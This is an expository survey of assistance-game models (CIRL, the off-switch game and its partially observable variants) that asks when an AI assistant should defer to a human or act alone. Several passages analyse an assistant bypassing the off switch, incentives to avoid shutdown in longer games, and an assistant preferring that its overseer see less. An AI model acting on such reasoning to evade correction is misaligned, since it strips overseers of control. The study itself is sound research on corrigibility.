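# Modeling a human's situated knowledge and skill in assistance games

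## Assistance games and what they assume the human knows

An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a person and a machine work for the same reward, but the machine does not know at the start what that reward is. Researchers use these models to study how a machine should help someone whose goals nobody has written down, and in particular when it should stop and let the person decide. The answers depend a good deal on what the model assumes the person can contribute.

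A cook who shares a kitchen with a robot knows what she wants for dinner. She may also notice things that the robot's sensors miss, such as a smell from the pan or a burner that runs hot. And she may have skills she cannot explain, such as taking the sauce off the heat at the right moment because it looks ready. Her wants, her senses and her skill would each give the robot a reason to pay attention to her, but the standard models include only her wants. In them, she sees no more of the kitchen than the robot does, and her abilities are a list of possible actions that both know in advance.

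### The cooperative game

Most later work on assistance games builds on the definition that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues gave in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (CIRL, 2016). An older technique, inverse reinforcement learning, takes a record of a person's behavior and computes the reward function that would make the behavior optimal. This has two drawbacks for building an assistant. A machine that adopted the reward function of a person reaching for coffee would pursue coffee for itself. The technique also assumes that the person simply gets on with the task, which is often a poor way to teach it. CIRL puts the human and the assistant in one game where both receive the human's reward, so the human gains from letting the assistant know what she wants and the assistant gains from finding out.

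The table below lists the parts of a CIRL game. The kitchen column uses a cooking task that Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues studied in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

| Part | Meaning | In the kitchen | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | How much of each ingredient is ready | Both see the current state |
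| Aᴴ, Aᴿ | The actions open to the human and to the assistant | Add one unit of bread, meat or tomato, or do nothing | Both know the lists and see each move |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | The ingredient counts go up | Both |
| Θ | The possible reward parameters, one of which, θ, is the true one | Sandwich or soup | Only the human sees θ |
| R | The reward for a state and a pair of actions, given θ | 1 for completing the meal she wants, otherwise 0 | Both know the formula and share the payoff |
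| P₀ | The prior probability of each starting state and each θ | Each recipe equally likely | Both |
| γ | The discount on later rewards | An early dinner counts for more | Both |

The game begins with a starting state and a θ drawn from P₀, and the human sees θ. In each round, both players observe the state, choose their actions, see each other's actions and receive the same reward. The human's policy can depend on θ and the whole history of play, while the assistant's can depend only on the history. An optimal policy pair maximizes expected reward, assuming the players could agree on it before the human learns θ.

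The definition can represent little else that she might know. A smell from the pan would have to be part of the state, which the assistant also observes, or part of θ. But θ is fixed before the first round and appears in the reward formula, not in T. It can therefore affect how much she values an outcome, but it cannot represent information she gets halfway through the meal or her knowledge of what will happen if the pan stays on the heat.

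Assistance games do include the human's abilities, as public information. In one example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human and a robot make office supplies, and θ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value of a paperclip to her, with 1 − θ the value of a staple. She can make two items in all, while the robot can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/3, and the robot starts out considering every θ equally likely. When it sees two staples, its best response is to act as though θ were 1/6 and make 90 more, which it expects to be worth 75 to her, against 50 for the mixed batch. Her two staples add little value by comparison, so her main contribution is the evidence they give the robot about θ.

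### Why a single secret makes the game solvable

If the cook ignores the assistant and works by habit, the assistant faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem for one agent that cannot see part of the situation. Here the hidden part is the recipe. The assistant keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and revises it after each observation. For example, if the cook reaches for a tomato, soup becomes more likely. The assistant then chooses the plan that does best on average under that belief, accounting for what it may learn along the way. One such plan would be to prepare meat now, then match her if she adds bread or tomatoes, and do nothing if she adds meat.

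In a CIRL game, the cook chooses her actions partly for their effect on the assistant's belief, rather than by habit, and the assistant interprets them accordingly. Games in which several players plan together using separate private information are very hard to solve in general, and the standard algorithms for them take doubly exponential time.

CIRL avoids this through a device from control theory, an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players see. Before each round, the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the human a rule that covers every possible θ, such as "tomatoes if you want soup, bread if you want a sandwich". The human follows the rule for her own θ. The coordinator sees her action and updates the probabilities over θ. That leaves one decision-maker with one hidden quantity, which is a POMDP again. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this POMDP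 needs only |S| × |Θ| states, and that every policy pair in the game has a counterpart in it with the same total reward. The assistant therefore needs only the current state and its belief about θ to act optimally, not the history of play.

The argument works because θ is the only private information. If the cook also made private observations as the meal went on, the coordinator's rule would need an entry for every sequence of observations she might have made, and the hidden state would have to include the sequence, so both would grow with every round.

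Even the reduced problem is large, because each of the coordinator's choices includes a rule giving the human's action for each possible recipe. With two ingredients and the option to do nothing, there are 9 possible rules for two recipes and 729 for six. Malik and colleagues removed the need to search over these rules. Because the human knows both θ and the state, a solver can take a given plan for the assistant, calculate the value to her of each of her actions, and keep only the best. With three recipes, this cut the solving time from about 395 seconds to a tenth of a second. With four, the older method ran out of memory, while theirs took 0.16 seconds. The assumption that she knows everything in the game therefore also makes larger games computable, which may be one reason it has lasted.

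Two papers from 2026 still assume that the human knows the objective. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) defines the objective as something only the human observes. It also still treats planning over the assistant's beliefs as too slow for a robot to do while it works, except in a special class of games where one human action can settle the goal. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets θ change from round to round and describes it loosely as a latent state, such as a preference, a type or an objective. The human sees each new θ before she moves, and the assistant sees her action and, afterwards, the reward.

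### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the same idea to a single decision. An assistant has one candidate action, a. It can carry out a at once, switch itself off, or announce a and wait for the human to either allow it or press the off switch. The action is worth U_a to the human, and switching off is worth zero. She knows U_a, but the assistant has only a probability distribution over it.

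Say the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The three options then come to:

- acting alone: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- switching off: 0
- deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, since she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad

Deferring beats the best alternative by 4, which is the 0.4 chance of the bad case times the 10 it would have cost. The assistant does not have to be badly torn for this to work. If it puts 0.95 on the good case, acting alone is worth 9 and deferring 9.5, and the gain disappears only at certainty. In general, for a human who allows an action exactly when its value is zero or more, the gain Δ is

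$$\Delta=\min\{\,E[U_a\mid U_a>0]\Pr(U_a>0),\;\; E[-U_a\mid U_a<0]\Pr(U_a<0)\,\}$$

which in the example is the smaller of 6 and 4. Neither term can be negative, so deferring is never the worse choice, and it is strictly better whenever the assistant thinks that the action could turn out either way.

All of this depends on the link between U_a and what she does. If a fair coin decided instead of her, waiting would be worth 1, half the value of acting alone.

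### Good's theorem

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their result resembles an older one. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that an agent who can make a free observation before choosing never expects to do worse by making it, and expects to do better if the observation might change the choice. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea back through Leonard Savage's 1954 textbook and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

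The proof comes down to one inequality. For each possible observation k and each act j, let g(k, j) be the probability of k times the expected utility of j once k is known. Then

$$\sum_k \max_j g(k,j)\;\ge\;\max_j \sum_k g(k,j)$$

On the left the agent chooses after seeing k. On the right it commits to one act for every k. With the numbers from the off-switch example, the entries are:

| | U_a = +10 | U_a = −10 | Sum |
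|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that can pick the better entry in each column gets 6 + 0 = 6, while one that has to pick a row gets at most 2. The difference is again 4.

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives several conditions for the theorem. The observation must not disturb what it measures, as it does when someone lights a match to check that it is dry. The agent must also expect to learn correctly and then to choose the best act. Skyrms's example of an agent who fails the last condition is a "compulsive loser" who draws the right conclusion from the evidence and then picks the worst option. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) adds that the agent's acts must not change the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about.

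The off-switch game differs from the setting of Good's theorem, in which the same agent learns and chooses. In the off-switch game, an assistant that waits leaves the choice to the human. This makes no difference if she is rational and perfectly informed, because she does exactly what the assistant would have done if it knew U_a. It can make a difference if she is not fully rational or lacks some information.

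### A human who makes mistakes

If the human makes the wrong call with probability ε in either case, deferring is worth 6 − 10ε, while acting alone is worth 2. The gain from deferring falls from 4 when she makes no errors to 3 at ε = 0.1 and zero at ε = 0.4. At ε = 0.45, deferring is worth only 1.5, less than acting alone.

An assistant that could hear her verdict and then decide for itself would lose nothing at that error rate. After she tries to stop the action, the chance that it is good is still about 55 percent, so the assistant would proceed and get its 2. It loses half a point only because it must obey her. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) has a parallel result for cautious agents, which work with a range of probabilities and judge each option by its worst case. It shows that free information can hurt such agents only if they must act on it.

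Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a subtler kind of error. Their human is Boltzmann-rational, which means that she picks better options more often and seldom errs when much is at stake. A parameter β sets how reliable she is. (In their formula a low β means a reliable human. Most later papers turn the scale around.) For an assistant whose belief about U_a is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they derived

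$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,E[\dot\pi]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here π̇ measures how steeply her probability of allowing the action rises with its value, and C is the event that she overrules the assistant's best guess. The first term grows with the assistant's uncertainty and with her sensitivity to the action's value. The second is the loss the assistant would expect if her interventions were random. When the assistant is certain, σ² is zero, and waiting for the human is worthwhile only if she never errs. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler's judgment is poor, so putting an off switch within the child's reach would be irresponsible.

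*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumptions that the robot's belief follows a bell curve and that the human's irrationality follows the Boltzmann formula. It proves that for any belief and any pattern of irrationality, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms the two main findings in a version where the human sends the robot a signal about her preferences. The robot never disables its off switch if she is fully rational, and if she is not, it keeps the switch only when it is uncertain about her preferences.

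Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, doubts that the argument carries over to actual AI agents, because an agent might not value learning, or might value it but not be certain that it will learn what people really prefer.

### The utility oracle

All these models treat the human as a utility oracle, meaning that she knows the value of every option and her choices reveal it, perhaps with some noise. In the recent paper *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), for example, the human's private "type" is a utility function together with a set of random errors. In each model, the oracle assumption enters at an identifiable line.

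| Model | Where the oracle enters |
|---|---|
| CIRL (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues) | The definition of Θ, whose members are "only observed by" the human; her strategy then takes θ as an input |
| Faster CIRL solver (Malik and colleagues) | The requirement that her action probabilities be a function of the expected reward of each action |
| Off-switch game (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues) | The human's policy, a function from U_a to the probability that she allows the action |
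| Repeated game (Ananthakrishnan and colleagues) | The first step of every round, in which she observes the current θ |

The Boltzmann formula adds noise to the human's choice but still assumes that she knows the true U_a, so it describes someone who knows the right value and sometimes picks the wrong action. A cook who has not noticed that the oil is rancid makes a different kind of mistake. She will confidently approve the dish every time, and she will not become more accurate when the dinner is important, as the Boltzmann formula would predict.

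U_a can, up to a point, stand for the human's knowledge of facts as well as her wants. A footnote in *The Off-Switch Game* notes that she may hold "some key datum" that the assistant lacks, and such a fact could well be what makes U_a negative. But a human who knows U_a must also know everything else that bears on it, including whatever the assistant has found out. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) makes explicit that in the original game the assistant observes nothing the human does not already know, which is why it can always leave the decision to her.

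The oracle's values must also be settled before play begins. London and Mohseni observe that decision theory generally assumes this, although people are often unsure what they value and work it out as they go.

The models do not require the human to be able to put her values into words. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she cannot write down her utility function, so the assistant has to learn from what she does. Even if she knows θ, the assistant may not learn it. In a block-building task with two possible shapes, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that a robot can go wrong by assuming that she is only doing the task and not also signaling what she wants. If it initially gives the shape she wants a probability below one third, it may build the other one whatever she does. The models therefore allow for knowledge that she can express only through action, as long as it is knowledge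 of what each outcome is worth. The cook who lifts the pan at the right second fits only if she is acting on a value that she already has for every second she might have chosen.

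## A human who sees what the machine cannot

CIRL has no place for the cook who smells, halfway through the meal, that the oil has turned. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study a broader model that does. A partially observable assistance game keeps every part of a CIRL game and adds three:

- Ωᴴ, the observations the human might make
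- Ωᴿ, the observations the assistant might make
- O, the probability of each pair of observations, given the new state of the world and the actions both players have just taken

Neither player necessarily sees the state or the other's moves, and each acts on its own record of what it has observed and done. The reward parameter θ is still fixed and visible only to the human. CIRL is the special case in which both players observe everything except θ.

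In the kitchen, the state could now include the condition of the oil and the temperature of the pan. The cook smells the food, and the robot reads a sensor under the burner. Because O depends on the players' actions, lifting the lid can change what the cook smells, and the robot's actions can affect what she notices. The model can also represent a cook who confidently approves a dish made with rancid oil and a robot whose chemical sensor has detected the problem.

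Her policy is only a rule that maps what she has observed to what she does, so she does not need to be able to describe the smell. The model does assume, though, that she knows what the smell indicates and how reliably. She also still knows the value of every outcome, but she may not know which outcome an action will bring. She is therefore a utility oracle about outcomes but no longer about actions.

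### Why the game becomes so hard to solve

CIRL stays manageable because of the imaginary coordinator, who sees only the information both players share and gives the human a rule for using what only she knows. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) develops this method for teams in general and uses a small example to show why it leaves fewer strategies to compare. Two controllers each see one shared bit and one private bit, then choose between two actions. A strategy must cover four combinations of bits, so each controller has 16 strategies and the team has 256 pairs to compare. A coordinator who reads the shared bit first only has to choose how each controller should respond to its private bit. That leaves 16 pairs of rules for each value of the shared bit, for a total of 32.

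The entire saving comes from the shared information, and private observations that accumulate over many rounds soon outweigh it. Suppose the cook gets one of two private signals in each round and has two actions. The coordinator then has 4 rules to choose from in the first round, 16 in the second, 256 in the third and about 4.3 billion in the fifth. In a CIRL game with two recipes and two actions, it would have 4 in every round. The coordinator can still be defined in principle, but as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, its single-agent problem is exponentially larger.

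No cleverer reduction can make the general case easy. Emmons and colleagues note that their games are equivalent to two-player decentralized POMDPs (Dec-POMDPs), the standard model of a team whose members see different things. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, settled how hard these are when the number of rounds is limited:

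| Who decides, and on what information | Complexity | What this means |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that sees the state | P-complete | Solvable in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem |
| One agent that sees part of the state (a POMDP) | PSPACE-complete | Probably not solvable in polynomial time; known exact methods take exponential time |
| Two agents that each see a different part (a Dec-POMDP) | NEXP-complete | Provably not solvable in polynomial time; probably needs doubly exponential time |

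Their proof turns a tiling puzzle into a game. The puzzle asks whether tiles of certain types can cover a large square grid without any neighboring tiles clashing. In the game, each player sees one randomly chosen square and names a tile for it. The team loses a point if the two answers could not belong to one valid tiling, for instance because they put different tiles on the same square. Neither player knows which square the other has seen, so they can be sure of never losing a point only if they have agreed on a tiling of the whole grid in advance. A short description of the game can represent an enormous grid, because the game gives the position of each square one binary digit at a time.

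According to Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, even finding an approximately optimal plan is this hard. They also identify easier classes of problems, including some in which each agent's actions affect only its own part of the world and its observations do not depend on the other agent. A cook and a robot working on the same pan would not meet these conditions.

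The game is much easier to solve when at least one player has no private information. Emmons and colleagues observe that it becomes a POMDP again if the players share everything they know. For the case where only the human has private information, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms for both players to learn near-optimal policies.

Another approach is to stop treating the human as a player. *AssistanceZero* (2025) draws her actions from a fixed model of human behavior, which reduces the assistant's problem to a POMDP. This POMDP is still hard to solve. An assistant trained on it with recurrent PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, did not help the modeled human at all. A fixed model also does not change how it responds when the assistant adopts a new plan, and much of what follows depends on whether the human does.

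### An off-switch game with two partial views

Garber and colleagues keep both players and both private views, but cut the game down to a single decision. Their Partially Observable Off-Switch Game runs as follows:

1. Chance draws a state of the world, S, from a distribution both players know.
2. The human makes an observation Oᴴ and the assistant makes an observation Oᴿ. The two may be related.
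3. The assistant carries out its candidate action a at once, shuts itself down, or waits.
4. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the assistant off.
5. Both receive u_a(S) if the action went ahead and u_o(S) if it did not.

The human's private preferences are part of S, so there is no separate θ, and she observes them along with her other facts. If the machine acts at once, it disables the off switch, but the payoff is the same as when it acts with her permission, so neither asking her nor bypassing her lowers the payoff in itself.

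As in CIRL, the players agree on an optimal pair of policies in advance, in this case before either has observed anything. Each then knows how the other will respond to any observation, but not which observation the other has made.

### The File Deletion Game

In the main example from Garber and colleagues, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has either "legacy" code for the job, which is compatible only with version 1.0, or "modern" code, which is compatible only with version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which it has. All four combinations of version and code are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

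| Value of running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

An assistant that ignored her would have to judge each kind of code by its average, which is +1 for legacy code and 0 for modern code. It would run the legacy code, which comes up half the time, and earn 0.5 on average.

If the assistant always waits, the human has to decide using averages. On version 1.0, the code is worth +3 or −5, an average of −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth −1 or +5, an average of +2, so she allows it. The pair earns (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average.

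The human and the assistant do better still if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The human still refuses on version 1.0 and allows on version 2.0, and the pair earns (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The next table gives the payoff of every plan the assistant could follow, assuming the human knows the plan and responds as well as she can.

| | Modern: run | Modern: wait | Modern: shut down |
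|---|---|---|---|
| **Legacy: run** | 0.5 | **1.75** | 0.5 |
| **Legacy: wait** | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| **Legacy: shut down** | 0 | 1.25 | 0 |

The best plan's extra 0.75 over always waiting comes from the one case in which she runs version 1.0 and the code is legacy. Her answers are the same under both plans. In that case she would turn down a gain of 3 if asked, and she would be right to, because she, unlike the assistant, could not rule out a crash. Always waiting does worse even than shutting down whenever the code is legacy, because on version 2.0 she lets the failing legacy code run.

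In the original off-switch game, waiting for a fully rational human is never the worse choice. That result depended on the assistant having no facts of its own. The human in this example is also fully rational and has private knowledge as well, yet an assistant that always waits for her gives up 0.75 in payoff. Consulting her about modern code still raises the payoff from 0.5 to 1.75. The example therefore supports asking her only where her knowledge could improve the decision, rather than always leaving the decision to her.

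### When one player can decide alone

If the human could also see what kind of code the assistant had, the assistant could always wait, and she would allow the code exactly when it was compatible. Their payoff would then be (3 + 5)/4 = 2, the highest possible in the game. If instead the assistant could see her version number, it could achieve the same payoff without ever asking.

Garber and colleagues generalize this with the idea of redundant observations. The assistant's observations are redundant if, once the human's observation is known, they provide no further information about the state:

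$$\Pr(S\mid O^H,O^R)=\Pr(S\mid O^H)$$

If the assistant's observations are redundant given the human's, some optimal policy pair has the assistant always wait, and if the human's are redundant given the assistant's, some optimal policy pair has it never wait. Neither result requires the better-informed player to know everything. A cook who sees a thermometer can decide alone if the robot has only a blurry picture of the same thermometer, even if neither knows whether the oil is fresh.

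We can see why by giving the robot a perfect copy of the cook's observation, which cannot lower the best payoff the two can reach. Neither then knows anything the other does not, so she could carry out any of their joint plans by herself while the robot always waits. Her decisions depend only on what she sees, so she would earn the same payoff if the robot had only its blurry picture again.

The original off-switch game fits this pattern, but it is less clear how often real assistants would. A machine that has read a codebase or inspected a shelf usually has some information that its user lacks, and in that case the theorem does not imply that the machine should always wait.

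### A better-informed human who gets asked less

Garber and colleagues apply a 2010 theorem of Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya to show that better observations for either the human or the assistant never reduce the payoff of the optimal policy pair. This extends Good's theorem to two cooperating players. One might also expect the assistant to defer more as the human learns more, since it can always defer to a human who knows everything it knows, but the result doesn't establish that.

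One set of observations counts as less informative than another if it could be produced by adding noise to each player's view separately, possibly with the help of a shared random signal. Noise that mixes the two views can be useful. In one example, an action is worth +2 if two hidden numbers differ and −1 if they match, and each number is 1 or 2 with equal chance. If each player sees one number, the pair can earn at most 0.75 on average. If the human sees only whether the numbers match and the assistant sees nothing, they can earn 1 on average, because the human knows when the action is worth taking even though neither player knows the numbers.

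However, giving the human more information can lead the assistant to ask her less often. In a variant of the File Deletion Game, there are three equally likely versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and two equally likely types of code.

| Value of running the code | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first she sees only the first digit of the version number. If it is 1, the average value of running the code is −0.75, so she refuses. If it is 2, she allows it. The assistant's best plan is to wait with both types of code, and the pair earns (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

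Then she learns to read the full number. She still refuses on 1.0, where the average is −2, but now allows the code on 1.1, where the average is +0.5. If the assistant kept waiting every time, the payoff would rise to 7/6. If it instead ran type A without asking and waited only with type B, the payoff would be 8/6, or 4/3.

Her answers about type A explain the change. When she saw only the first digit, she refused type A on both 1.0 and 1.1. This gave up a gain of 1 but prevented a loss of 2, so it was worth asking her. With the full number, she refuses type A on 1.0, where it would have helped, and allows it on 1.1, where it does harm, so the assistant now does better on type A without asking her. She answers this way because she has to use one rule for both types of code, and the large stakes in the type B column now determine that rule.

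Giving the assistant less information can have the same effect. In another example, an assistant offers to fix the bugs in a programmer's code. The programmer knows whether she is a novice or an expert, and the assistant sees whether the code has few, some or many bugs.

| Value of the assistant's fixes | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

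An assistant that can tell all three cases apart waits when there are few or some bugs and acts alone when there are many. When it waits, the human allows the fixes if she is a novice and stops them if she is an expert. This secures every good outcome and avoids every bad one, for a payoff of 11/6. If the assistant cannot distinguish "some" from "many", it waits only when there are few bugs, and the payoff falls to 5/3. It acts in the merged category because fixing the bugs there is good on average, even for an expert. Always waiting would give only 3/2, because an expert would refuse every time and miss the +2.

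Both results concern how often the assistant asks, and in both the pair earns more with better information, so someone who cares only about the payoff has no reason to object. But giving the human better information or the assistant worse information is not a reliable way to keep the assistant under human control, which someone might want for reasons other than the payoff.

### What waiting tells the human

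An assistant that waits only in some cases gives the human information by waiting. Under the best plan in the File Deletion Game, the assistant asks only about modern code, so a human who knows the plan can infer that the code is modern as soon as the assistant asks.

In that game, her answers would be the same without the inference. But the inference would matter under the opposite plan, which waits only with legacy code. She could then infer from being asked that the code was legacy, and she should allow it on version 1.0 and refuse on version 2.0, the reverse of her usual answers. If she didn't make that inference and answered as usual, she would turn down the +3 and accept the −1, so the plan would earn −0.25 instead of 0.75.

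Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, works through a case in which the signal decides whether an accident happens. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show whether the shelf bracket is sound, which the floor operator cannot see. She puts the chance of a bad bracket at 30 percent. By her values, the grab is worth 430 if the bracket is sound and −840 if it is not, so on average it is worth

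$$0.7\times 430-0.3\times 840=49$$

The robot can only act or ask, and asking costs 100. In this case the bracket is bad. If the operator treats a request for oversight as carrying no information, she will approve the grab, because she would intervene only if she thought the chance of a bad bracket was above about 34 percent. The robot can predict this, so it goes ahead without asking, and the grab is likely to bring down the stack. If both understand that the robot asks only when the bracket is bad, she can infer from the request that it is bad, and she stops the grab.

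Tong calculates that this understanding is worth 96 on average compared with never asking, even though the robot assigns only a 50 percent chance to the operator having values that make a collapse so bad. The robot knows about the danger in either case, and the operator's knowledge of what a request means prevents the accident.

Some signals work even when the person does not notice them. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, someone has to pick a version of a software package from a list, and only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with her system. It cannot talk to her, but it can remove entries from the list, and its best plan is to remove the incompatible ones. She can then take the list at face value, choose any remaining version, and still benefit from what the assistant knows. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to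 hide anything from her in this way.

### A human who ignores the signal

People may not draw these inferences. Garber and colleagues therefore consider a human who decides as if the assistant's choice to wait told her nothing. She allows the action when

$$E[\,u_a(S)-u_o(S)\mid O^H\,]>0$$

whereas a human who reads the signal would also condition on the fact that the assistant waited. The assistant knows how she decides and plans around it.

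They give two practical reasons for studying her. First, in experiments where players cannot coordinate beforehand, people tend to reason only one or two steps about each other, and this human reasons one step. Second, she is much easier to plan for. Even with a single round, finding the optimal policy pair is NP-complete, which means that no efficient general method is known and probably none exists. The proof uses a classic problem, dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. In the corresponding game, each player sees one point, and the action is good only if the two points are linked. Under the best plan, the assistant waits when its point is in one group, and the human says yes when hers is in the other. If she ignores the signal, planning no longer requires solving this problem. Her rule follows from her own averages, the assistant's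 best response follows from her rule, and both can be computed in polynomial time.

The drawback is that more information can now leave the pair worse off. In the next game, the human observes a number from 1 to 3, the assistant observes A or B, and all six combinations are equally likely.

| Value of acting | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +2 | −3 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 |

If the human can tell only whether her number is 3, she allows the assistant to act whenever it is not, because acting is then worth 0.25 on average. The assistant waits when it sees A and shuts itself down when it sees B, and together they earn (1 + 2)/6 = 1/2. If she can see the exact number, she refuses when it is 2, because acting is then worth −0.5 on average, and the payoff drops to 1/3.

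She refuses because of the −3 under B. But the assistant would have shut itself down on B, so being asked would have meant that the −3 could not happen. A human who understood this would have allowed the action on 2 and kept the payoff at 1/2. The loss comes entirely from the missed inference. As Garber and colleagues observe, such a loss could give an assistant that shares her goals a reason to prefer that she see less.

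By contrast, giving the assistant more information never makes it do worse with such a human. Her behavior does not depend on the assistant's plan, so the assistant can treat her as part of its environment, and the standard single-agent result about the value of information applies.

The puzzles about deference also remain when the signal is ignored. In both the three-version game and the bug-fixing game, the human's part in the optimal plan is to do what she would have done anyway based on her own averages, so the assistant still asks less often when she learns more or when it learns less. Signaling therefore cannot fully explain the effect. Garber and colleagues give a more basic explanation: new information changes the set of situations in which the pair can act and still avoid the bad cases, and reaching the best such set sometimes takes more waiting and sometimes less.

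### Rewarding deference for its own sake

A designer who wants the assistant to wait regardless of what each player knows can reward waiting directly. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes this in response to the results of Garber and colleagues. The assistant has five separate objectives, and waiting for the human has so much weight that no gain on the task can outweigh it. The others, in decreasing order of weight, are keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game this assistant always waits when it can, whatever each player observes and even if the human makes mistakes.

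In the File Deletion Game as it stands, an assistant following the scheme would choose the plan that earns 1 over the one that earns 1.75. (Nayebi's version also lets the assistant send messages, which could reduce the loss.) That loss may be acceptable in exchange for control, particularly if the payoff leaves out some of what the human cares about. But the assistant would wait in the same way for a human who knew nothing. Nayebi also proves that such obedience alone does not guarantee a good result for her. The proof that she does not lose on average assumes that she stops the action whenever she should, given her information, and that switching off is not harmful on average to begin with. Because the scheme makes the assistant defer regardless of what the human knows, it leaves open when her knowledge would be a reason to defer.

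### Free questions, one round and a rational human

Garber and colleagues list several assumptions that they expect to fail in practice. One is that asking the human carries no penalty. Freedman and Gleave had already shown that the main results of the original off-switch game depend on this assumption. Suppose each question in the File Deletion Game reduced the payoff by c. The best plan, which asks only about modern code, would earn 1.75 − c/2 because it asks half the time, while always waiting would earn 1 − c. Always waiting would be worse than ignoring the human once c exceeded 0.5, but asking only about modern code would remain worthwhile until c reached 2.5. A penalty for asking therefore strengthens the case against constant deference in this example.

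The game also ends after one decision, so when the assistant bypasses the human, neither of them faces later consequences or learns anything for next time. Garber and colleagues expect that longer interactions could create further incentives to avoid shutdown.

The human in the game is fully rational, except in the variant where she ignores the signal. She knows the payoff table, the probabilities and the assistant's plan, and she calculates correctly. This is a modest assumption for the person with the version number but a strong one for a cook going by smell, who would have to know how often that smell means trouble, how bad the trouble would be, and what she can infer about the robot's sensors from its silence. The game lets her act on a cue she cannot describe, but it assumes she already knows how to interpret the cue correctly.

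The two players also share a single payoff, and Garber and colleagues warn that it may not capture everything the human wants. A plan that bypasses her could maximize that payoff and still worry her. They leave open whether their examples, which are small tables built to make a point, are "natural", in the sense of arising often in the real world. One table is enough to refute the claim that a better-informed human always gets asked more, but it doesn't show how often she would be asked less.

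## A human who cannot say what she knows

None of the off-switch games so far lets the players speak. The computer owner in the File Deletion Game knows her version number and could read it out if the rules allowed it. By contrast, a cook who smells that the oil is starting to overheat may take the pan off the heat at the right moment but be unable to describe what she noticed.

### Adding messages to the off-switch game

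Garber and colleagues extend their game by giving each player a message set, which is a fixed list of signals. After both players have made their observations, and before either acts, each sends the other one signal from its list. Economists call such messages cheap talk because they affect the payoff only by changing what the listener does. The signals have no built-in meaning, so the players agree in advance on what each one stands for.

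A human with as many messages as possible observations can report exactly what she sees. With fewer, she has to use the same message for different observations, and with only one she can tell the assistant nothing. This suggests a simple model of inarticulate knowledge: the differences she can see and act on but that her messages are too few to convey. (Garber and colleagues do not propose this reading themselves. They treat message sets as a limit on communication in general.)

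In the File Deletion Game, two messages are enough for a full report. If the human states her version number, the pair earns (3 + 5)/4 = 2, the same as if the assistant could see the number. Without messages, the best plan earns 1.75, which is 0.25 less. The whole loss comes from the assistant running legacy code without asking when it does not know the version. A quarter of the time, it runs that code on version 2.0, where the code fails and lowers the payoff by 1.

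Her inability to report the version has a larger effect on the value of being able to wait. When she cannot report it, the best plan that never waits earns 0.5, so being able to wait is worth 1.25. When she can, the assistant can earn the full 2 without waiting, so being able to wait is worth nothing.

Garber and colleagues prove in general that if the human has at least as many messages as possible observations, there is an optimal policy pair in which the assistant never waits. She can report everything she observes, so the assistant has her information as well as its own and can decide alone. By the same argument, if the assistant can report everything it sees, there is an optimal pair in which it always waits. If both can report everything, the payoff is the same whichever one decides.

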